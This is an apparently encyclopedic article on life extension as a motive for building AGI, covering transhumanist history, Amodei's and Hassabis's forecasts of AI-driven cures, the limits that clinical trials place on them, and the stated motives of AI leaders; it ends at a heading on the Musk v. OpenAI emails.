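# Life extension as a motive for building artificial general intelligence, and how researchers' motives differ

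## What life extension is and how it came to be linked with AGI

Life extension means lengthening human life by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some people want AGI because they think it could make life extension possible soon enough to save people now alive, including themselves.

The simplest argument for building AGI to extend life is that a machine better at science than humans might prevent deaths from disease and ageing. These cause most of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the machine could stop people dying, its arrival date would decide who lives, and a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book against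 building such machines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The arithmetic depends on large assumptions. A machine that could explain ageing would still have to devise a treatment, doctors would have to test it, and factories would have to make enough of it, so many people would die in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published a forecast in 2024 in which this stage goes quickly. The machine would also have to be safe enough not to kill everyone.

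### The terms

Life extension goes beyond treating single diseases. A drug that cures one cancer leaves the patient to face heart disease or dementia a few years later, whereas a treatment that returned a 75-year-old's tissues to the state of a 40-year-old's would lower the risk of all three, though it would not abolish death. The evolutionary biologist Michael Rose, in an essay for the Immortality Institute's *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004), defines ageing as an inexorable fall in rates of survival or reproduction that continues even with plenty of food, no predators and almost no contagious disease. By this definition *Hydra*, a small water animal, hardly ages, because its survival rates showed no substantial fall over very long periods. Rose calls such animals biologically immortal, although they do still die.

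Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. For example, someone who had 20 years left at 65 would still have 20 left at 66. A person could then rely on a series of partial treatments, if they arrived fast enough, instead of a complete cure for ageing. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, reports that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by about three months a year for 150 years, a quarter of the pace required. Even that figure overstates progress, because life expectancy at birth also rises when fewer infants die, which does nothing for a person of 65.

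Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An AGI could do a job in a biology laboratory, while a superintelligence could discover in an afternoon what the whole laboratory had missed for years. The singularity is a predicted period of very rapid change that AI brings about once it surpasses humans. For example, machines might design better machines, and a century's worth of inventions might arrive within a few years. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death.

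Much of the disagreement about how quickly to build AGI depends on a distinction from moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, which here mostly means people now alive. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Suppose that waiting 50 years would make superintelligence much safer. Most of today's adults would die during the wait, which is a very large loss on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, that loss is small compared with the benefit of lowering existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

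Bostrom has argued from both positions. In a 2003 paper, he argued that every year of delay in settling the universe forgoes an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, because what matters most is that the settling happens at all. His 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view instead. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct.

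### From cell repair to superintelligence

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described nanotechnology, which would build things by placing individual atoms. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in the foreword that tiny devices could travel along capillaries, enter living cells and repair them, healing disease and undoing the damage of age. He added that the same methods could assemble vast numbers of tiny processors into intelligent machines. Drexler covered the subjects in separate chapters, first "Thinking Machines" and later "Engines of Healing" and "Long Life in an Open World". Minsky, at least, treated AI and long life as two products of one technology, and did not yet present either as a means to the other.

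Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tied life extension more closely to AGI. Bostrom still cites Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) for the idea of moving a mind into a computer and keeping backup copies. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec expected that growing computer power over the next half-century would allow robots that learn like mammals.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and argued for replacing the body altogether. He observed that centuries of better health care had raised the average life span, but the maximum had stayed near 115 years. In his view, curing each disease would not change that, because cells make random errors in too many ways for the body to correct them all. He concluded that people should replace their organs as they fail, and eventually the brain. No one could build a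 machine of a trillion parts piece by piece, but Minsky calculated that a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would finish in about 17 minutes. (With the hundred trillion synapses he mentions later, the job would take a little over a day.) People could then decide how long to live, "with the option of immortality". Minsky admitted that the builders would also need to know how each synapse behaves, and he dated the new machines only to "the decades to come".

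The Extropians advocated artificial superintelligence as a way to overcome death. Max More founded their organisation, the Extropy Institute, in 1990, according to the transhumanist association Humanity Plus. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of Bostrom, describes the Extropians as libertarian transhumanists who hoped to eliminate disease, suffering and even death by altering genes, by nanotechnology or by leaving the body for a supercomputer. Bostrom joined their online discussion group in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. Daniel Hill, a friend from his student days, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever". Yet Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a book-length warning that such a machine might destroy humanity. So a person can strongly want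 a longer life and still recognise the danger. That wish may even increase the fear, since someone who hopes to live for centuries has more to lose.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into personal advice. According to the summary of WBUR's radio interview *Living Forever* (2004), biology, computing and nanotechnology were converging so fast that human life might become essentially unlimited within a couple of decades. The Washington Post's *Kurzweil’s Quest For Eternal Youth Sets Group Abuzz* (2004) reported that he told a conference at MIT that autumn that science would develop therapies to stop and even reverse ageing within 10 to 20 years. His new book, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, advised readers to follow a programme of diet, exercise and supplements so that they would still be alive when the therapies arrived. In 2024, 20 years later, doctors still had no treatment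 that stops ageing in people. Kurzweil was 56 when he spoke, so his forecast also put the therapies within his own likely lifetime. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had noticed the same habit among her colleagues.

### Bruce Klein and the first AGI workshop

In the 2000s, the small communities devoted to defeating death and to building AGI began to overlap. Bruce Klein belonged to both. He chaired the Immortality Institute, an online organisation with the mission "to conquer the blight of involuntary death", and commissioned its 2004 book, which reprinted Minsky's essay beside pieces by Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey. De Grey, a biologist of ageing, had started out in artificial intelligence, according to the biography in Edge's *Aubrey de Grey*. Klein also travelled around the United States for months to interview supporters of life extension on camera, and had more than a hundred hours of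 tape by the time of Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein*.

Klein went to film several people, including Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher in Maryland. Goertzel was then trying to build a field around what he privately called "real AI". He had needed a better title for a book on the subject, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article, as Goertzel acknowledges in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he convinced Klein that building AGI systems that could solve the biology of life extension was one very good way to approach immortality, and then asked him to help raise money for the research.

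Investors were not interested, and Klein decided that the subject needed a higher profile first, so he and Goertzel organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel recruited the researchers. Admission was free, and they covered the expenses from their own limited funds, mostly Klein's. Goertzel (2007) recalled that researchers from universities and IBM met outspoken futurists there, including Yudkowsky, and that many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. Klein became president of Goertzel's company, Novamente. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, the first of an annual series, and the AGI Conference Series names Klein and Goertzel as its creators.

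Goertzel says that he would not have thought of running conferences without Klein's nudging, so the wish for immortality did help to create the AGI community. This is good evidence about one organiser but weak evidence about the people who came. The organisers, quoted in KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006), gave a purely technical aim, which was to move AI on from specialised problem-solving to human-level and general intelligence. Goertzel had wanted to build such machines since childhood, and he used the promise of longevity partly to persuade Klein, who already cared about it and whose help he needed.

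### Repairing the body and copying the mind

"Immortality" in these texts refers to two different plans. In the lecture where he described the workshop, Goertzel called them biological immortality (living on in one's own body) and cyber-immortality (continuing in a computer or a robot).

In the first plan, AI does the research to find drugs, gene therapies or cell-repairing devices, and the patient is plainly the same person after treatment. In the second plan, the computer becomes the new body. Brain, Goertzel and Sententia (2007) published talks in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* on how that might work. Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, described several methods: playing back memories by probing the brain with an electrode, slicing and scanning the brain, sending in tiny machines to record or replace each neuron, or registering the position of every atom. He thought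 some version would probably be possible within 40 years, but conceded that nobody had a good idea of how to register the atoms.

Copying, unlike repair, also raises a question of identity. Goertzel asked whether an upload is really you or "just some guy who's trying to be you". One answer is to transfer the brain gradually, 1 percent each day, so that there is no point at which the old self stops and a new one starts. But if the original brain survives, there are two people at the end, each with a separate stream of experience. This matters for the argument from daily deaths, because if the copy is somebody else, copying saves no one who was going to die. Bostrom's 2026 argument avoids the problem because it requires only rejuvenated bodies, with uploading as an optional extra.

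Brain preservation is a fallback for people who expect to die before either plan succeeds. It means preserving a dying person's brain structure, by cold or chemicals, in the hope of later revival. The Immortality Institute's book includes an essay on it by the cryobiologist Brian Wowk. Anyone who trusts brain preservation has less reason to hurry AGI along, because they could wait for it while preserved.

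### Other reasons for wanting AGI

Many people want AGI for reasons that have little to do with ageing. Some are curious, and regard building a mind as the best way to find out how minds work. Some want to benefit humanity in other ways, such as by ending poverty. Others want profit, power, or the status of being first. Some would prefer that nobody built it yet, but think a less careful rival will, so they want to build it before the rival does.

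One person can hold several of these motives at once, partly because a single project can serve them all and partly because one motive can lead to another. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early community-building was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's work. He wanted the money for the sake of the research. Curiosity can likewise lead to a wish for a longer life. When Minsky presented the ideas in his 1994 essay to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that lives were already too long, but his scientist friends said they had so many problems to solve that they could use many centuries. These polls were informal, with no numbers beyond that fraction, but the friends' answer shows why it is hard to sort people into separate "curiosity" and "life extension"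 groups.

Motives are also hard to identify because outsiders usually know only the stated motive, the reason a person or project gives in public, and people choose that reason with an audience in mind. Motives are easier to tell apart when they call for different actions. For example, a researcher who only wants to understand minds could accept, if impatiently, a ten-year pause that would make AGI much safer. A 75-year-old who hopes for treatment might not live until the pause ended. Someone racing a careless rival would first want to know whether the rival would pause too.

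## The case that AGI would speed up medicine and lengthen lives

A 75-year-old who hopes AGI will save them would need treatments within about a decade. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, argued in October 2024 that AI could produce them that fast.

### Amodei's argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he defines more strictly. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff, and could work alone for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A machine that only matched ordinary professionals would be an AGI in the usual sense, but Amodei's forecast would not apply to it.

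Amodei does not expect such a machine to transform medicine overnight. He asks, as economists do, how much it helps to add more of one thing when another is scarce. An air force with no planes left gains little from hiring pilots. Similarly, a brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

Even so, he thinks biology is short of brilliant thinking. He estimates that researchers make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Many are tools, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

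Amodei believes that more talent would produce discoveries like CRISPR gene editing at least ten times as often. A tiny number of people make such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small and neglected, so money was probably not the main constraint. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so a million AI biologists could pursue them at the same time.

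If AI made medicine advance ten times faster, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He does not predict a larger speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and every experiment takes time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, since extra copies of the AI cannot shorten a single round of experiments.

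The tenfold figure is, by Amodei's own account, a guess, and the history behind it can be read in other ways. Scientists who have made one great discovery tend to get the best laboratories and students, which helps them make a second. CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight, because a biologist in 1990 had thousands of bacterial oddities to choose from. An AI would have to choose among them too, and each wrong guess would use up an experiment.

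### How he reaches a lifespan of 150

Amodei expects a century of progress to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths. He bases some of this on existing trends, noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in 100 years, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. His cancer forecast therefore requires AI to deliver somewhat more than a century of progress at the current rate.

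Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also extrapolates from the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, to suggest that another century's progress would double it again, to 150. At Davos in January 2025, he argued that if doubling the human lifespan would take 100 years, and AI can do a century of biology in 5 to 10, the doubling could come in 5 to 10 years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

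The conclusion follows, but the first premise is doubtful. On Amodei's figures, the 20th century added 35 years to life expectancy, and another 35 would bring it to 110. He reaches 150 only by assuming a second doubling. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) extends the trend in world life expectancy, which rose by about a quarter of a year per year. At that pace it would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 only in the 24th century. On that basis, a compressed century would add about 25 years, a large gain but far from a doubling. According to the essay, even the slow rise to 150 is almost certainly a fantasy.

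The past gains in lifespan also came from different sources. The medical website Peter Attia MD attributes them to sanitation, fewer infant deaths, antibiotics and preventive treatment of heart disease. If one of two siblings would have died at birth and the other at 80, saving the baby can double their average lifespan without anyone living past 80. Rich countries cannot repeat this gain, because nearly all their babies already survive. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different treatments from those that saved children. He trusts the trend anyway, because he argues that smooth trends in complex things always come from adding up very different causes.

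He also has some biological evidence. Drugs have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years, so he concludes that humans are not at a theoretical limit. The turtles' lifespan doesn't show, however, that a drug could make humans live that long. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Will humans start living to 150 soon?*, points out that humans have already evolved longer lives over the last 100,000 years and made their surroundings safer. He calls the species "overclocked", like a computer chip running above its intended speed.

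Amodei hopes that a lifespan of 150 would bring people to longevity escape velocity, though he adds that this may not be biologically possible.

### Hassabis and the end of disease

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In a television interview in April 2025, reported in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. Two days after the broadcast, he wrote more cautiously that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*.

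In June 2026 Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year (Nickson, 2026, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*). The ten-year version, in which disease ends by about 2035, would then leave roughly five years to discover, test, manufacture and distribute everything that earlier AI has not already found.

Amodei has since become warier of advertising such hopes. In August 2026 he wrote on X that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, and that most people think it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026). He accepted the criticism that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises. He also spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

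His admission does not refute the 2024 forecast, because the 5 to 10 years start only once powerful AI exists. If powerful AI arrived early, he expected the whole list of cures between 2031 and 2036. But nobody can check the forecast yet, and both forecasters have money at stake. Amodei's company was heading for a stock market listing when he wrote the post, and Hassabis also runs a drug company.

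### Why faster discovery does not bring equally fast cures

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials in patients. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but trials take as long as before, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 6.4. If trials also became ten times faster, the whole process would take one year. The table shows how the total depends on both stages.

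| Discovery | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | none |
| 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 times |
| instant | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| 0.4 years | 3 years | 3.4 years | 2.9 times |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1 times |

Once discovery is fast, only shorter trials would make the wait for a new drug much shorter. AI could still increase the number of drugs much more than it shortens the wait for each one. Ten times as many candidates could go through trials at the same time, if there were enough patients, hospitals and money. But when the first generation of drugs fails and researchers need its results to design the second, the wait doubles to 12.8 years, which is already outside Amodei's window.

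Hassabis thinks discovery is the slow part of developing a drug. He told his interviewer, Roberto Nickson, that the time is spent searching for the right drug, although trials must still validate it at the end. Nickson was not persuaded, arguing that bringing a drug to market takes over a decade and that, if testing took ten years, patients would still wait that long for a cure even if AI found the drug within weeks. Hassabis also gives a figure of ten years, but for designing a drug. If his figure includes trials, as Nickson's does, AI can reduce only part of it to weeks.

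Discovery has slow steps. Cells may need days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of long-term effects in people can last for decades. The data are also often poor. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in bulk, recalls that the results did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty also identifies slow experiments and poor data as the bottlenecks in cell biology. A more intelligent scientist can choose better experiments and learn more from each, but still has to wait for cells to grow.

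Animal tests can also be misleading. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease, so scientists engineer them to develop something like it, and a drug that works in these mice may do nothing for patients. An AI that judged its drugs only by results in mice might therefore choose drugs that don't help people.

Doctors then test the drug in trials. In phase 1 they check its safety in a small group, and in phase 2 they look for the right dose and for early signs that it works. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. CTech's *Anthropic wants to disrupt drug discovery* reports that when Anthropic announced it would look for new drugs itself, people in the industry doubted that it could reshape the business, and scientists argued that the real challenge was proving that drugs work in humans.

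Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and doctors need a huge trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients. A drug that worked extremely well could therefore get through trials much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. He allows roughly a year per drug and a few attempts, which would put medicine near the bottom row of the table.

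The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, though, because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a pill to prevent Alzheimer's would take many years even if the pill worked perfectly, because healthy volunteers take that long to develop the disease. If a drug has a large effect, a trial needs fewer patients, but researchers must still wait for the disease to develop and for any side effects that appear only after ten years.

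AI can improve the trials as well. Amodei expects better cell and animal models, and possibly simulations, to predict what a drug will do in people. The drug company Insilico Medicine already uses one of its AI programs to predict and improve the outcomes of its trials, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Better predictions could save a lot of time by weeding out drugs that would have failed after years of testing. Replacing trials with simulations would be harder, because regulators would first want to see a simulation correctly predict the results of many real trials, and those trials would take the usual time.

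Amodei thinks some of the delay is bureaucratic, and he suggests that AI could help reform the trial system or set up jurisdictions with lighter rules. He worries less about what happens after approval, because people generally use new medicines once they exist, unlike nuclear power, for example. But how quickly a treatment reaches patients depends partly on the medicine. A factory can press billions of identical pills, whereas CAR-T therapy starts with each patient's own cells, so nobody can stockpile it. Poor countries may also wait longer than rich ones, and Amodei says that eradicating infectious diseases worldwide depends on what happens to poverty and inequality.

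### Why ageing is harder to test than a disease

If a drug could let people who now die at 85 live to 100, a trial that gave it to 50-year-olds and tracked how long they lived would last more than 35 years.

A trial in older volunteers could show fairly soon that a drug helps old people survive. Suppose 10,000 people in their seventies each have a 2 percent chance of dying in a given year, and half of them take a drug that cuts that risk by a fifth. After a year, about 100 people have died in the untreated half and 80 in the treated half, a gap that could easily be chance. After four years the numbers are about 400 and 320, and the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the trial could not show that the drug doubles the human lifespan until the volunteers had lived for decades more. Amodei concedes in a footnote that humanity might achieve the doubling within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years and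 not yet know it.

Researchers could avoid the wait with a biomarker, a measurement of the body that stands in for the outcome they care about. Doctors already judge some drugs by their effect on blood pressure, because high blood pressure leads to strokes. The main candidates for ageing are ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. Researchers fit a clock to samples from many people of known age, or to records of who later died, and can then check within months whether a treatment lowers the estimate. Amodei guesses that a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing still missing.

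He adds that it must be "non-Goodhart-able". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. Grey hair is a fair guide to someone's age, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen their life. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them, until a large trial in the late 1980s found that the treated patients were more likely to die. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the biggest effect on an ageing clock might well find one that changes the clock's reading without slowing ageing.

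Researchers can learn something from aging clocks about who is likely to die sooner. But nobody has yet shown that turning back a person's clock with a drug makes that person live longer. Showing this for the first time would take a long trial, although trials of later drugs of the same type could then be shorter.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how far AI-designed drugs have come and what takes time in developing them. In this disease, scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

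The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, had 71 patients in China and lasted 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a full breath. Those on the highest once-daily dose, 60 mg, gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. A gain is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse. But the patients were split among several doses and a placebo, so the groups averaged fewer than two dozen people, and 12 weeks is short for an illness that lasts for years.

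The phase 3 trial should give a firmer answer. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat them for 52 weeks. Patients are randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The trial's main measure is how much breathing capacity each group loses in a year. The first patient took the drug in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026), and Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of the phase if all goes well, which would be 2029 or 2030. Rentosertib had the US regulator's special status for rare-disease drugs by February 2023, so the steps after discovery will have taken at least six years, much as in the worked example.

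Insilico describes this as the world's first phase 3 trial of an innovative drug from generative AI. Chemists have used other kinds of software to design drugs for decades, so whether it is a first depends on what counts as generative AI. In April 2026 Chinese regulators cleared an inhaled form of rentosertib for a phase 1 study of about 80 people. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) counts it as the company's 13th programme with permission for human trials, though such permission is not evidence that a drug works.

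Insilico also reports that in a 2026 study of rentosertib, biological age fell after treatment on six independent ageing clocks. Agreement among six clocks makes it less likely that a quirk of one clock explains the result. But rentosertib is for people with a serious lung disease, and a drug that reduces scarring or inflammation could lower the clocks' estimates without slowing ageing in the rest of the body. John Griffin, a medical doctor who knows someone with pulmonary fibrosis, welcomes the research in *The Arising* (2026) but warns against false hope. He still considers breathing and safety the decisive tests.

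Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is less far along. He founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and said in early 2025 that it would have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. He gave up running Google DeepMind in August, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. In November the company raised $5 billion and announced positive results from work done before human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). When the drug maker Merck became a partner a week later, the first test in people was still to come, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026). Five years from founding to a first trial would not be slow for a drug company,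 though it is slow compared with "months or maybe even weeks".

Anthropic has started its own laboratory research and bought a small biotechnology company, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*. Fortune (2026) reported that agents based on Anthropic's AI model Claude help the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute analyse and label data and coordinate research, work that can make a project take years. But Amodei's forecast depends on an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, and he stresses that he does not mean a tool for analysing data.

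### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who want AGI for medical reasons often conflate three claims. One is that AI speeds up research, and the evidence for this is already good. Scientists had worked out the structures of about 1 percent of known proteins in 60 years, and AlphaFold predicted 200 million structures in about a year. Rentosertib, a drug aimed at a target found with AI, has reached phase 3. Neither advance needed AGI, so people who want only faster research could get much of it from narrower systems.

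A bolder claim is that AGI would cure most diseases. Amodei makes a reasonable case that far more scientific talent would eventually do it, and his critics mostly question how soon. The timing matters because, at today's rate of about 62 million deaths a year, well over half a billion more people would die of disease and ageing if the cures took 25 years instead of 10.

The boldest claim is that AGI would end ageing in time for people now alive. That would have to be biologically possible, and nobody has yet slowed ageing in humans and shown that they live longer. Amodei's figure of 150 years is far below the life expectancy of about 1,400 years that Bostrom considers in his 2026 paper. The claim is also much more plausible for the young than for the old. A healthy 30-year-old can expect about 50 more years, so the treatments could take four times as long as Amodei predicts and still arrive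 in time. A 75-year-old can expect perhaps 12 more years, and would probably have to take a drug against ageing before anyone could prove that it worked.

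## What the builders of AGI say drives them

Many people building AGI talk about curing disease, but most entered the field for another reason. Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes closest to being an exception, because he connects his career to a death in his family.

### Amodei and his father's illness

Amodei's father Riccardo died of a rare illness in 2006. Amodei, then a graduate student at Princeton, moved from theoretical physics to biology. The illness had killed half its patients, but within four years a new treatment let doctors cure 95 percent of them, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, said this was the difference between his father most likely dying and most likely living.

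At Princeton he studied how whole groups of cells in the retina send signals, and at Stanford he studied proteins in and around tumours. The work persuaded him that the problems of biology were "beyond human scale", because understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI was starting to improve quickly, and it seemed to him the only technology that could do the work of so many people. He joined the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu in November 2014.

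On this account, Amodei wants cures to reach other families sooner. No treatment can help his father now, and Amodei doesn't present AGI as a way to save himself.

But Amodei's interest in AI began before his father's death. He told an interviewer that Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* inspired it "back in 2005", according to Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*. He found parts of the book wild, but accepted its central idea that growing computer power would eventually lead to human-level AI. His father's death probably gave him a use for that idea.

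His account has also varied a little. In Fortune (2025), he said the cure rate jumped three or four years after the death. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, he said the disease became curable "two years later", according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. The difference may be a slip of memory, and it doesn't cast doubt on the death or the change of career. But he now uses the story to make a case to the public, telling it in 2025 to rebut people who called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, and in 2026 to explain his company to investors.

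### Hassabis, Hinton and Sutskever

Demis Hassabis's first motive was curiosity. He was a chess prodigy, then designed computer games, and later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, studying memory and imagination. DeepMind's early motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis has often told interviewers that he wants AGI as a tool for understanding the universe. He has also worked seriously on disease, one of the problems AGI might solve, through AlphaFold and his drug company. He wants longer and healthier lives for everyone, but he would probably have built AI without that hope.

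Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wanted to know how the brain works. He began building artificial networks in the 1970s partly to test ideas about real ones. Two of his wives later died of cancer, and he hopes AI will help doctors diagnose it earlier. His losses resemble Amodei's, but they came after he had chosen his field, so they cannot explain why he chose it.

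Hinton is also wary of very long lives. At an *MIT Technology Review* conference in 2023, he said that a digital mind is immortal in a sense, because its owners can store its connection strengths and run them on new hardware. This would not work for people, because each brain's connections suit only that brain. He mentioned Kurzweil's wish to live forever and joked that immortality for old white men would be a very bad idea.

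Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, has described being disturbed as a small child by his own consciousness, and later wanting to know how learning works. Better health is one of several benefits he expects from AI. In the documentary *iHuman* (2019), he predicted that AI would solve disease and poverty but also create new problems. In 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

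### Kurzweil and Goertzel

Kurzweil openly says he wants a longer life for himself. His father died of heart disease at 58, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil takes dozens of supplements a day and, in case they fail, has arranged to have his body preserved at very low temperature, a practice called cryonics. He has also kept boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, hoping an AI could use them to recreate his father. Kurzweil shares Amodei's hope of sparing other families such a loss, but he also hopes to reverse his own.

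Ben Goertzel wants both a thinking machine and a very long life, though he wanted the machine first. His company Biomind used AI to analyse the genes of long-lived fruit flies bred by Michael Rose, and he later helped to start Rejuve.AI, which collects health data for research on ageing. He would have had little reason to do either if he had talked about longevity only to win over Bruce Klein or to raise money.

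### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in March 2026 that discovering cures is "perhaps the most important way to increase quality of life long-term", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*. He was writing about everyone's quality of life, but he has also shown an interest in his own survival. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, for a refundable deposit of $10,000. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said.

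Elon Musk is the clearest example of someone building AGI for reasons other than living longer. In a 2022 interview he opposed efforts to make people live for a very long time, arguing that most people never change their minds and that society would stop developing if they didn't die. At Davos in January 2026 he called ageing a very solvable problem, but repeated his worry that society would stagnate. He has, however, claimed that AI could give everyone the medical care that the US president gets, according to Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past*. His stated reasons for building AI are to keep others from controlling it and to understand the universe, which he gave as the goal of his company xAI in 2023.

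### Emails and notes from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable mission for profit. The case made public what several of these people wrote to each other, and to themselves, years before ChatGPT.

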